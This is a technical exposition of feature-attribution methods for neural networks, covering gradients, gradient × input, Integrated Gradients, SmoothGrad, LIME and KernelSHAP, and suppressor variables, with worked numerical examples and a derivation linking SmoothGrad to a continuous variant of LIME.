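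Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps show where an object is. They treated the pixels that were brightest in the map (the top 5%) as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation method to classify the rest. They drew boxes around the results and entered a competition for locating objects, where their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from class labels, so the gradient carries information about location. It's hard to say how much, because the segmentation method also helped locate the objects.

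### One score per word

A text classifier turns each word into an embedding, so the gradient contains a list of slopes for each word. Two common methods reduce this list, g, to one score. The *norm* is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *dot product* multiplies each slope by the corresponding entry of the word's embedding, e, and adds the products.

The norm of the gradient measures how fast the output changes if the embedding moves slightly in the most effective direction. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the output, and there may be no word in that direction. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding can be positive or negative, and it estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros. With embedding e = (0.5, −1) and gradient g = (2, 1), the norm is 2.24 and the dot product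 is 0, so the word looks important by the first measure and irrelevant by the second.

DNA is a simpler case. Networks usually receive each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the dot product then equals the slope for the letter present. Estimating a mutation's effect requires the difference between the slopes for the new letter and the old one.

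### Sensitivity, contribution and gradient × input

The norm measures sensitivity, while the dot product is an attempt to measure contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose value after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. (Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attributions, although both describe a single input.)

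*Gradient × input* carries the linear model's contribution, weight times value, over to a network:

Ri = xi · ∂z/∂xi

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product of the gradient and the input as an estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero, made by following the tangent plane to that point. The product accounts for whether a feature is present, which the gradient alone does not, and it also makes saliency maps look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image appears in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. A feature with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

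Another weakness is that gradient × input can jump suddenly at the corner of a ReLU. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of ReLU(x − 10). As x rises past 10, gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10, although the output is still almost 0.

For the example network at (2, 1), gradient × input gives (2·0, 1·1) = (0, 1). The estimated change in the logit from setting x1 to zero is therefore 0, but the logit would actually drop from 5 to 1. The scores add up to 1, whereas setting both features to zero would lower the logit by 5, from 5 to 0.

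### Saturation

The first feature, x1, is *saturated* at (2, 1), meaning that it matters to the output but small changes to it have no effect. Using the logit only partly resolves the 2016 objection about confident predictions. It raises the slope for x2 from 0.0066 to 1, but the slope for x1 stays at zero because the two routes through the hidden layer cancel. Multiplying that slope by the input still gives zero.

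In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues measured how common such flatness is in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal appearance. The probability of the top class levelled off in every case, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. This happened even for photographs whose final probability was well below 1, so saturation isn't confined to confident predictions. The logits and the values in the hidden layers levelled off too, so the sigmoid or softmax is only part of the problem.

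A photograph in the same paper shows how this can affect an explanation. GoogLeNet recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels were evidently not needed for the prediction. Their gradients could still be correct, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and blacking out an area is a large one.

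Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient's length stays well above zero even where the output is flat along the path from black. If black is 0, the slope along this path at full brightness is the sum of the gradient × input scores. If the output is flat there, that sum is close to zero, so individual scores can be large only if positive and negative ones cancel.

Methods that remove features one at a time can also miss saturation. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, two features both equal 1, and the output stops increasing once their sum reaches 1. Deleting either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so their importance shows only when both are deleted.

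### Integrated Gradients

If the slope at the input is zero but the slopes on the way there were not, it makes sense to collect slopes along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this in 2016 and gave it its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies each entry by the distance its feature travels:

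IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xi (at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to the change in output, z(x) − z(x′), a property called *completeness*. At any point on the line, the output's rate of change with α is the sum of (xi − x′i) · ∂z/∂xi over all features. Adding up this rate from start to finish gives the total change, and each feature's score is the part that comes from its own term.

In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). On the first half of the line, x1 is below 1 and the logit's slope with respect to x1 is 4. On the second half, that slope is 0. The average slope is 2, and x1 changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 2 = 4. The slope with respect to x2 is always 1, and x2 changes by 1, so its score is 1. The scores add up to 5, the full change in the logit from baseline to input.

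The scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 changes only within the flat region, so the scores are (0, 1). They are still complete, because the logit at (1, 0) is already 4. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys an absence of signal and gives a network output near zero. They use a black image for photographs and a list of zeros for word embeddings. No real word has an embedding of zeros, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. A feature that equals its baseline value still gets a score of zero, so the black ball's pixels score zero against a black baseline.

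Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit between features. For a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature. Shapley values, which average over every order of switching the features on, give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

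They also used the method on a network that predicts the type of answer to a question. The word scores mostly made sense, with "how many" counting as evidence for a numeric answer. But "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which is the kind of accidental rule an explanation should expose.

Software approximates the integral with an average over m points. With three equally spaced points in the example network, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the score for x1 is 2.67 instead of 4, and the total is 3.67 instead of 5. The shortfall shows that three points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that developers compare the total with its expected value in this way. They found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5% on most networks, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

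The choice between logit and probability matters more here than for a plain gradient, because the sigmoid's factor changes along the line. For the probability, the scores in the example network are about (0.43, 0.06), so x1 gets about seven times as much credit as x2 instead of four times. The 2017 definition uses an output between 0 and 1, and current researchers don't treat the logit as an obvious improvement. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses the probability, and switching its method to the logit lowered a faithfulness score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

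The long flat stretch may be one reason. Miglani and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients of the logit for 2,500 photographs on each of three image classifiers and split the line at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its change:

| Network | Share of the line needed for 90% of the change | Size of scores from the flat remainder, relative to the first part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
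| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

By completeness, the scores from the flat part of the line add up to only a tenth of the total change. But individually they are larger in size than the scores from the first part, because large positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. The final map therefore looks more like the noisy scores from the flat part than the scores from the part where the output changes most. Averaging over the line gives x1 a nonzero score in the example network, but in a deep network it also includes many slopes from regions where the output barely changes. When the output is a probability close to 1, the factor p(1 − p) can shrink those slopes. Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output along the line and, if much of it is flat, comparing the result with scores from the steep part alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) addresses the same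 problem.

### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of deep networks often look speckled. Samek and colleagues illustrate a likely cause with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. From frame to frame, the gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster than the score itself. Smilkov and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale, between two images that a person can't tell apart. The slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly on the way from one to the other, although the network classified every image in between correctly. They concluded that the slope at one exact point means less than an average over its surroundings, and proposed *SmoothGrad*:

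SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [∇z(x + ε1) + … + ∇z(x + εn)]

where ∇z is the gradient of the logit and each ε is random noise from a bell curve of width σ (with this kind of noise, the average also approaches the weights of a linear model fitted to the noisy copies). Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond n = 50.

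SmoothGrad deals with erratic slopes by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. It helps with saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. In the example network at (2, 1), noise of width 0.5 rarely takes x1 below 1, and the averaged gradient is about (0.09, 0.98). With a width of 1, it is about (0.54, 0.84). These averages are still sensitivities, so they don't add up to a change in output.

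The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that a speckled map might be accurate because the network relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would make the explanation prettier but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also objects that the noise pushes some values outside the valid range, for instance beyond pure white, where the network's gradients reveal little about real images.

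### What the scores cost

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients repeat the plain gradient's two passes at many points, which multiplies the cost:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | about 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Removing one pixel at a time (224 × 224 image) | 50,177 | 0 |

The points don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. For comparison, LIME's 2016 text experiments used 15,000 forward passes per review.

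Standard software makes all of these methods easy to run. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) presents a library for PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, that covers both gradient methods and methods that alter the input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes gradient methods as the fastest kind and also offers SmoothGrad × input, which multiplies the smoothed slopes by the feature values. The usual settings have hardly changed since 2017. The comparison in *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses SmoothGrad with 50 copies and noise at 10% or 15% of the range, and Integrated Gradients with 50 or 100 steps from a black image.

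## How is a linear surrogate fitted, and what do its weights mean?

LIME does without slopes and works only from the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

### From an input to masks and back

The analyst first chooses an interpretable representation, which determines the units the explanation can refer to. Ribeiro and colleagues use words for text and *superpixels* for images. Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, found by a standard segmentation program. The original input is then represented as a row of ones, one per unit. A *mask* is the same row with some ones changed to zeros, which mark absent units. For the review "not a bad film", the mask (0, 1, 1, 1) stands for "a bad film".

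A given set of units can't capture every behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label.

LIME then draws N random masks. In the 2016 paper, it first draws how many units to keep, with every number equally likely, and then which ones. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), a paper that generalises the method, describes a different rule, in which each unit is kept independently with probability 1/2. The two rules produce very different samples. With 20 patches, the second rule keeps at least 19 in only about 2 of every 100,000 masks, while the first does so in 1 of every 10, if the number kept is drawn from 1 to 20.

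Each mask must be converted back into an ordinary input before the network can process it. Units marked 1 keep their original content, and units marked 0 receive a reference value. In a text, that means deleting the word. In an image, the patch has to be filled with something. Ribeiro and colleagues paint it grey, and Tan and colleagues list black, a blurred copy of the patch and the patch's average colour as other common choices. Integrated Gradients requires the same choice of baseline.

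LIME then runs the network on every altered copy and records the probability of the class being explained. Each class requires its own surrogate. Running the network takes most of the time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network.

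### The weighted fit

Copies that resemble the original should count more, so LIME gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original x:

π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For images, D is the straight-line distance. For text, it is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of word counts. The *kernel width* σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

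LIME then looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the network's output on a copy, z′ is the copy's mask, and the sum runs over all N copies. The first part is the squared error, with nearby copies counting most. Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K nonzero weights and infinite otherwise, so it acts as a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

Finding the exact minimum would mean trying every set of K units, and there are more than ten billion ways to pick ten words out of fifty. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select the units with the *lasso*, a regression that also penalises the total size of the weights. A high penalty keeps every weight at zero, and as the penalty drops, units enter the model a few at a time. LIME stops when K units have entered. Because the penalty has also shrunk their weights, LIME keeps only the selection and fits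 those K units again by least squares. Tan and colleagues describe the usual implementation as a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so still shrinks them somewhat.

Other linear surrogates follow the same outline with different components. The software toolbox *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) splits the procedure into six steps that a user can replace independently. One of its variants, for tabular data, uses a small decision tree instead of the linear model.

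### Removing features from the example network

For the example network at (2, 1), let "absent" mean zero and let all four masks count equally. The last column gives the surrogate's output when it is fitted to the probability:

| Mask | Input | Logit | Probability | Surrogate for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | 1.048 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.927 |
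| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.676 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.555 |

When all masks count equally in the fit, the surrogate's weight for a unit is the average change in output from switching that unit on. Switching on x1 raises the logit by 4 whether or not x2 is present, and switching on x2 always raises it by 1, so the weights are (4, 1). The constant is 0, and the fit is exact.

The probability is less tidy. Switching on x1 raises it by 0.48 when x2 is absent but only by 0.26 when x2 is present, because the sigmoid has already begun to flatten. The average is 0.37. For x2 the two changes are 0.23 and 0.01, with an average of 0.12. A linear model has no way to express that the features add less together than separately, so it misses every output by 0.055. At the very input that it is supposed to explain, it gives a probability above 1. Its R², the share of the variation in the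 network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is still 0.93. (The formula in the LIME paper leaves out the constant, which would force the surrogate to output 0 on the empty input. The weights would then be 0.74 and 0.49.)

x1 has the largest weight in both surrogates, even though it is saturated and its gradient is zero, because a surrogate measures the effect of removing an input, not of changing it slightly. The altered copies contain only x1 = 2 and x1 = 0, so the flat part of the network's response between 1 and 2 doesn't affect the fit. A network whose logit rose steadily as x1 went from 0 to 2 would get the same surrogate if it gave the same four outputs.

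### What the settings control

The kernel width decides how much the surrogate reflects the removal of many units at once. Suppose D² is simply the number of missing units, as in Tan and colleagues' formula. For the probability in the example network, the weights become:

| Kernel width σ | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (all masks equal) | 0.372 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
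| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.015 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.262 | 0.011 |

As the kernel narrows, each weight approaches the effect of removing its unit alone from the complete input. The weights do not converge to the gradient of the probability, (0, 0.0066), because even the nearest altered copy is missing a whole unit.

A narrower kernel isn't always better. In the earlier example, two features both equal 1 and the network's output stops rising once their sum reaches 1, so removing either one alone changes nothing. If all four masks are weighted equally, each feature gets a weight of 0.5, because the mask that removes both lowers the output. As the kernel narrows, that mask has less influence on the fit, and both features' weights shrink to zero. Tan and colleagues give the default width for images as 0.25, which is narrow by this formula.

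The fitted weights become more precise as the number of samples, N, increases. Two features allow only four masks, but 20 patches allow over a million, so LIME samples masks at random, and a second run gives somewhat different weights.

A smaller K makes the explanation shorter but less complete. With K = 1, the explanation of the example's probability contains only x1, and R² drops from 0.93 to 0.84. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant in their experiments and suggested it could be as large as the user can handle.

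The choice of baseline can completely change the explanation, as it did for Integrated Gradients. If "absent" means x1 = 1, the logit's weights are again (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the dataset average, a random training example and, for text, a paraphrase of the sentence.

### KernelSHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues picked their kernel because it seemed reasonable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for sample weights that would give the surrogate provable properties. Their method, *KernelSHAP*, is the same regression on masks without the limit K. A mask with s of the M units present gets the weight

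π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of masks with exactly s units present. With four units, a mask with one or three units present has a weight of 0.25, and a mask with two has 0.125. Nearly empty masks therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, while LIME's kernel favours only the nearly complete ones.

The formula divides by zero for the empty and the complete mask, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the surrogate's constant must therefore exactly equal the network's output on the empty input, and the constant plus all the surrogate's weights must exactly equal the output on the original input.

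The resulting weights are the Shapley values. Each one is the effect of switching on a unit, averaged over every order in which the units can be switched on. Lundberg and Lee report that, for similar accuracy, estimating all the values together by regression takes fewer runs of the network than estimating each one separately.

They prove that these are the only weights with three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the constant and the weights add up to the network's output on the original input.
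- *Missingness*: a unit that is absent from the original input gets a weight of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the network changes so that a unit's effect is at least as large as before, whatever other units are present, its weight doesn't fall.

LIME's weights have the second property, but with its usual settings they can violate the other two. For example, a model with three input units might output 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. A surrogate fitted with equal weight on all eight masks gives each unit a weight of 1/4 and has a constant of −1/4, so it outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for the complete input. KernelSHAP gives each unit a weight of 1/3 and has a constant of 0, so its surrogate correctly outputs 1.

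For the example network's probability, KernelSHAP's weights are again 0.37 and 0.12, because the two kinds of averaging coincide for two features. Its constant is 0.5, which makes it exact on the complete and empty inputs but wrong by 0.11 on the two masks in between. Its squared error over the four masks is twice that of the surrogate fitted with equal weights on the masks. With many units, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the masks, so its weights only approximate the Shapley values.

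The three properties hold for any definition of "absent", so they don't help the analyst choose one. Lundberg and Lee define an absent feature by averaging the network's output over the values the feature could plausibly take given the features that are present. In practice they treat the features as independent and fill in each value without regard to the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both methods. Filling in values independently produces inputs unlike anything in the data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Filling them in based on the features that are present requires a second model of how the features are related, and it can credit a feature that has no effect on the network merely because it is correlated with one that does.

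### Reading a single weight

A unit is either present or absent, so its weight in a surrogate is its contribution, which corresponds to weight times value in an ordinary linear model. For the lender's applicant with an income of 6 and one missed payment, a surrogate with a baseline of zero has a weight of 3 for income and −2 for the missed payment.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee measure each feature's contribution relative to its average value. If the lender's formula gives missed payments a weight of −2 and applicants have missed 0.5 payments on average, an applicant who has missed none gets a contribution of −2 × (0 − 0.5) = +1. With a baseline of zero, her contribution would be 0 under the same formula.

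In either case the weight describes the lender's score. People usually also expect a feature with a large weight to be related to the outcome being predicted. The doctor's check of LIME's flu explanation, for example, makes sense only if a symptom with a large weight is related to flu. But a linear model can predict perfectly and still give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome.

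### Suppressor variables

Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on brain recordings and read its weights as a map of the places involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed with a very small example why this can go wrong. One sensor picks up the brain signal y together with a disturbance n, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

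x1 = y + n, x2 = n

The model x1 − x2 recovers y perfectly, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although x2 alone contains no information about y. A feature like x2, which improves a prediction without being related to the target, is called a *suppressor variable*.

When y = 1 and n = 3, the input is x = (4, 3). A surrogate that sets absent inputs to zero gives the first sensor a weight of 4 and the second a weight of −3. These weights are faithful, because setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4. But the negative weight does not mean that activity at the second sensor is evidence against the signal.

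Gradients have the same problem. The gradient of this model is (1, −1) at every input, and so is the gradient of a neural network that has learned to compute x1 − x2. Ranking the features by weight doesn't solve the problem either. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues construct two correlated channels for which the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92.

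In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out how several explanation methods behave in a two-feature problem of this kind. The suppressor's weight relative to the informative feature's is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s1 and s2 are the sizes of that noise. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score unless c is zero. Tests that delete a feature and measure the change in the model's performance don't reveal the problem, because deleting the suppressor makes the model worse.

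A few methods in the same analysis give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the sensor example the output is y, which has zero covariance with x2, so the second sensor scores 0. The methods that succeed all use statistics of the training data, whereas a gradient or a LIME surrogate uses only the model and one input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the argument to explanations of nonlinear models.

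### How much does it matter?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues turn the example into a general objection in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). They argue that using feature scores to diagnose models, discover scientific facts or choose interventions assumes that a feature with a nonzero score is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't guarantee this. In one example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a nonzero weight. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease might then reject a sound model. A hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex might likewise be discriminating, or it might be removing the influence of sex from another feature.

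The two cases can also turn out differently in use. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark in a photograph could get a high score as a suppressor, and that a model using it this way doesn't necessarily lose accuracy when the watermark disappears. In the sensor example, if n is always zero, then x1 = y and x2 = 0, so x1 − x2 is still correct. A model that recognises horses by their watermark would fail if the watermark disappeared. An engineer can't tell from the scores alone which kind of model she has.

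It is much less clear how often suppressors dominate real explanations. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) argued in response to the original neuroimaging paper that its examples were special cases with a weak signal. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting patient, invented an experiment with two conditions, and added an artificial signal to a known set of electrodes in one condition. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without the signal seldom ranked among the ten most important, and these false alarms disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each electrode separately also produced some false alarms.

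This is decent evidence that the problem is not universal. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda didn't vary how the noise was correlated across electrodes, and that correlation creates suppressors. They also concede that it is hard to know whether a real dataset resembles the favourable cases.

A different answer is to accept the example and ask what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant with a biologist looking for genes. The applicant wants to know why the model rejected her and what would change its output, so a feature that the model subtracts belongs in her explanation, and the weights (1, −1) are right. The biologist uses the model only to learn about the genes. I think this answers the objection when the goal is to explain the model, but the doctor with her flu patient is closer to the biologist.

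We also can't score each feature by its own association with the target. Suppose the target is 1 exactly when two coins land the same way up. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so a rule that credits only associated features gives both coins zero, although together they determine the answer. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that scoring features one at a time is insufficient. Yet considering features together gives suppressors credit again. They describe a patient who ate breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the food already accounts for the glucose. Shapley values computed with conditional filling therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes.

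Martin and Haufe remove this effect by treating the other features as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. A glucose value set this way would carry no information about diabetes or breakfast, so the carbohydrates get a score of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which in general nobody can recover from the network or its training data alone.

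## When do the two give the same answer?

A linear surrogate can reproduce a gradient explanation exactly if the analyst fits it to copies of the input with random noise added instead of parts removed. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME (Continuous LIME), a stripped-down version of LIME. Both methods add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to copies of the input. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over the copies, while C-LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on them by ordinary least squares. As the number of copies grows, the two explanations converge to the same numbers.

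### Why the fitted weights equal the average gradient

One feature is enough to follow the argument. Let a be a random copy of the input x with noise of width σ, let f be the network's output, and write E[…] for the average over all such copies. The surrogate w·a + b should minimise

E[(f(a) − w·a − b)²]

For any slope w, the best constant b makes the average error zero. The copies average to x, so b = E[f(a)] − w·x. With this b, the average squared error is

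var(f(a)) − 2w·cov(a, f(a)) + w²·σ²

Here var is the variance, and cov(a, f(a)) = E[(a − x)·f(a)] is the covariance, which is positive if the output tends to be high when a is high. As a function of w this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

w = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

With several features, the same calculation gives w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is independent across features and has the same variance σ² in all of them, each feature's weight is again its covariance with f(a) divided by σ².

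Nothing so far involves the network's gradient. It comes in through a result known as Stein's lemma. The bell curve φ has a height at a proportional to e^(−(a − x)² / 2σ²), so its slope is φ′(a) = −(a − x)·φ(a) / σ². We can therefore replace (a − x)·φ(a) with −σ²·φ′(a) in the covariance:

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·φ(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a)·φ′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)·φ(a) da

The last step uses integration by parts to move the derivative from the bell curve to the network. The leftover terms at infinity vanish because the bell curve falls off quickly. The final integral is the network's slope averaged over the copies. Dividing by σ² gives w = E[f′(a)], which is SmoothGrad.

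We can check this on the second feature of the example network, which contributes ReLU(x2) to the logit. With x2 = 1 and σ = 1, the average of ReLU(a) is 1.083 and the average of a·ReLU(a) is 1.925. The covariance is therefore 1.925 − 1 × 1.083 = 0.84, and dividing by σ² = 1 gives a fitted weight of 0.84. SmoothGrad averages the slopes, which are 1 for the 84% of copies with a positive x2 and 0 for the rest, so it also gives 0.84.

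Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, which is too broad because integration by parts fails if the output jumps. Suppose a model outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at 0, where it is undefined, so SmoothGrad gives 0, but a line fitted to noisy copies around 0 (with σ = 1) has a slope of 0.40. ReLU networks have corners but no jumps, so the theorem holds for them, though not for decision trees or random forests.

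### What the theorem removes from LIME

C-LIME lacks four parts of ordinary LIME:

- the masks that switch words or patches off,
- the discretisation that LIME applies to tables by default, which sorts each numerical column into bins and records only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original,
- the weights that make nearby copies count more,
- the limit on the number of nonzero weights.

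The proximity weights could be restored without breaking the equivalence. Multiplying a Gaussian noise density by a Gaussian kernel gives a narrower Gaussian, so weighting the noisy copies has the same effect as adding less noise. For example, noise of width 1 with a kernel of width 1 is equivalent to unweighted noise of width 0.58.

Making the surrogate sparse also has little effect on the agreement. When the noise is independent across features, leaving one feature out of the fit doesn't change the weights of the others, and the best fit with K features keeps the K largest SmoothGrad entries. Agarwal and colleagues also work out the effect of a ridge penalty, which replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the penalty's strength and I is the identity matrix. When the noise is independent and has the same width for every feature, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

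LIME and the gradient can give different answers when LIME uses masks or discretisation, because these replace a continuous feature with a binary one. For the logit of the example network at (2, 1), LIME with masks gives the weights (4, 1), while the gradient is (0, 1). *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes LIME as an approximated version of the gradient, which is accurate for C-LIME but not for LIME with masks.

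Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) show in *S-LIME* that a very narrow kernel can keep LIME from producing an explanation, because almost all the weight goes to the complete input. In their example, a random forest trained on wine data, LIME returned zero for every feature. S-LIME instead fades each patch partway towards the baseline rather than switching it off, so the patch's presence is a number between 1 − σ and 1. If the network is differentiable, the fitted weights approach the gradient with respect to presence as σ shrinks. For a black baseline, by the chain rule, this gradient equals gradient × input summed over the patch.

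In the example network, if σ is 0.5 or less, x1 never drops below 1, and the fitted weights for the logit are (0, 1), the same as gradient × input. At σ = 1, where the copies fade each feature by anywhere from 0% to 100%, the weights are (4, 1), the same as LIME's. The method can't be used on text, because a word is either present or absent.

### How many copies are enough?

The theorem is about averages over infinitely many copies. Agarwal and colleagues also derive how many copies bring each method within a distance ε of its limit, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

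- SmoothGrad: n ≥ C·(G/ε)²·ln(d/δ)
- C-LIME: n ≥ C·d·ln(d/δ) / m², where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ²

Here d is the number of features, G is the largest possible length of the gradient, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and C is an unspecified constant. The C-LIME bound also assumes an output between −1 and 1. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of copies for SmoothGrad. Adding features hardly changes SmoothGrad's bound, which grows with the logarithm of d, but C-LIME's bound grows slightly faster than d.

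Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks with ten nodes per hidden layer on artificial data (2 features), records of Polish companies that might go bankrupt (15 features), and online shopping sessions (11 features). They explained every test case with both SmoothGrad and C-LIME and measured the average distance between the explanations. On all three datasets, the explanations converged with about 100 copies, far fewer than the bounds require. SmoothGrad needed fewer copies than C-LIME before its explanations stopped changing much between neighbouring inputs. Convergence was slower for a bankruptcy network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

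The C-LIME bound implies that very narrow noise requires more copies, but in the experiments the explanations converged faster with narrower noise. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains the discrepancy. One reason to expect the observed result is that the network's outputs contain no measurement error. If the network is linear across all the copies, d + 1 copies that don't happen to line up therefore determine its slopes exactly. At noise 0.1, three copies are enough for the example network.

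The figure of 100 doesn't apply to images. A least-squares fit without a penalty needs at least as many copies as it has unknowns, which is 50,177 for a 224 × 224 image with one feature per pixel. SmoothGrad uses only about 50 copies, since each one gives a slope for every pixel. The equivalence lets people estimate SmoothGrad without access to a network's internals, but this is practical mainly for tables with a modest number of columns.

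### The size of the neighbourhood

SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same answer at any noise width, but that answer depends on the width. For the example network at (2, 1), both give the ordinary gradient, (0, 1), when the noise width is 0.1. At width 1, both give the (0.54, 0.84) already computed for SmoothGrad. The first component is 0.54 because about 13.6% of the noisy copies have x1 between 0 and 1, where the slope is 4.

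| Explanation of the logit at (2, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, noise 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, noise 1 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| The same, multiplied by the input | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
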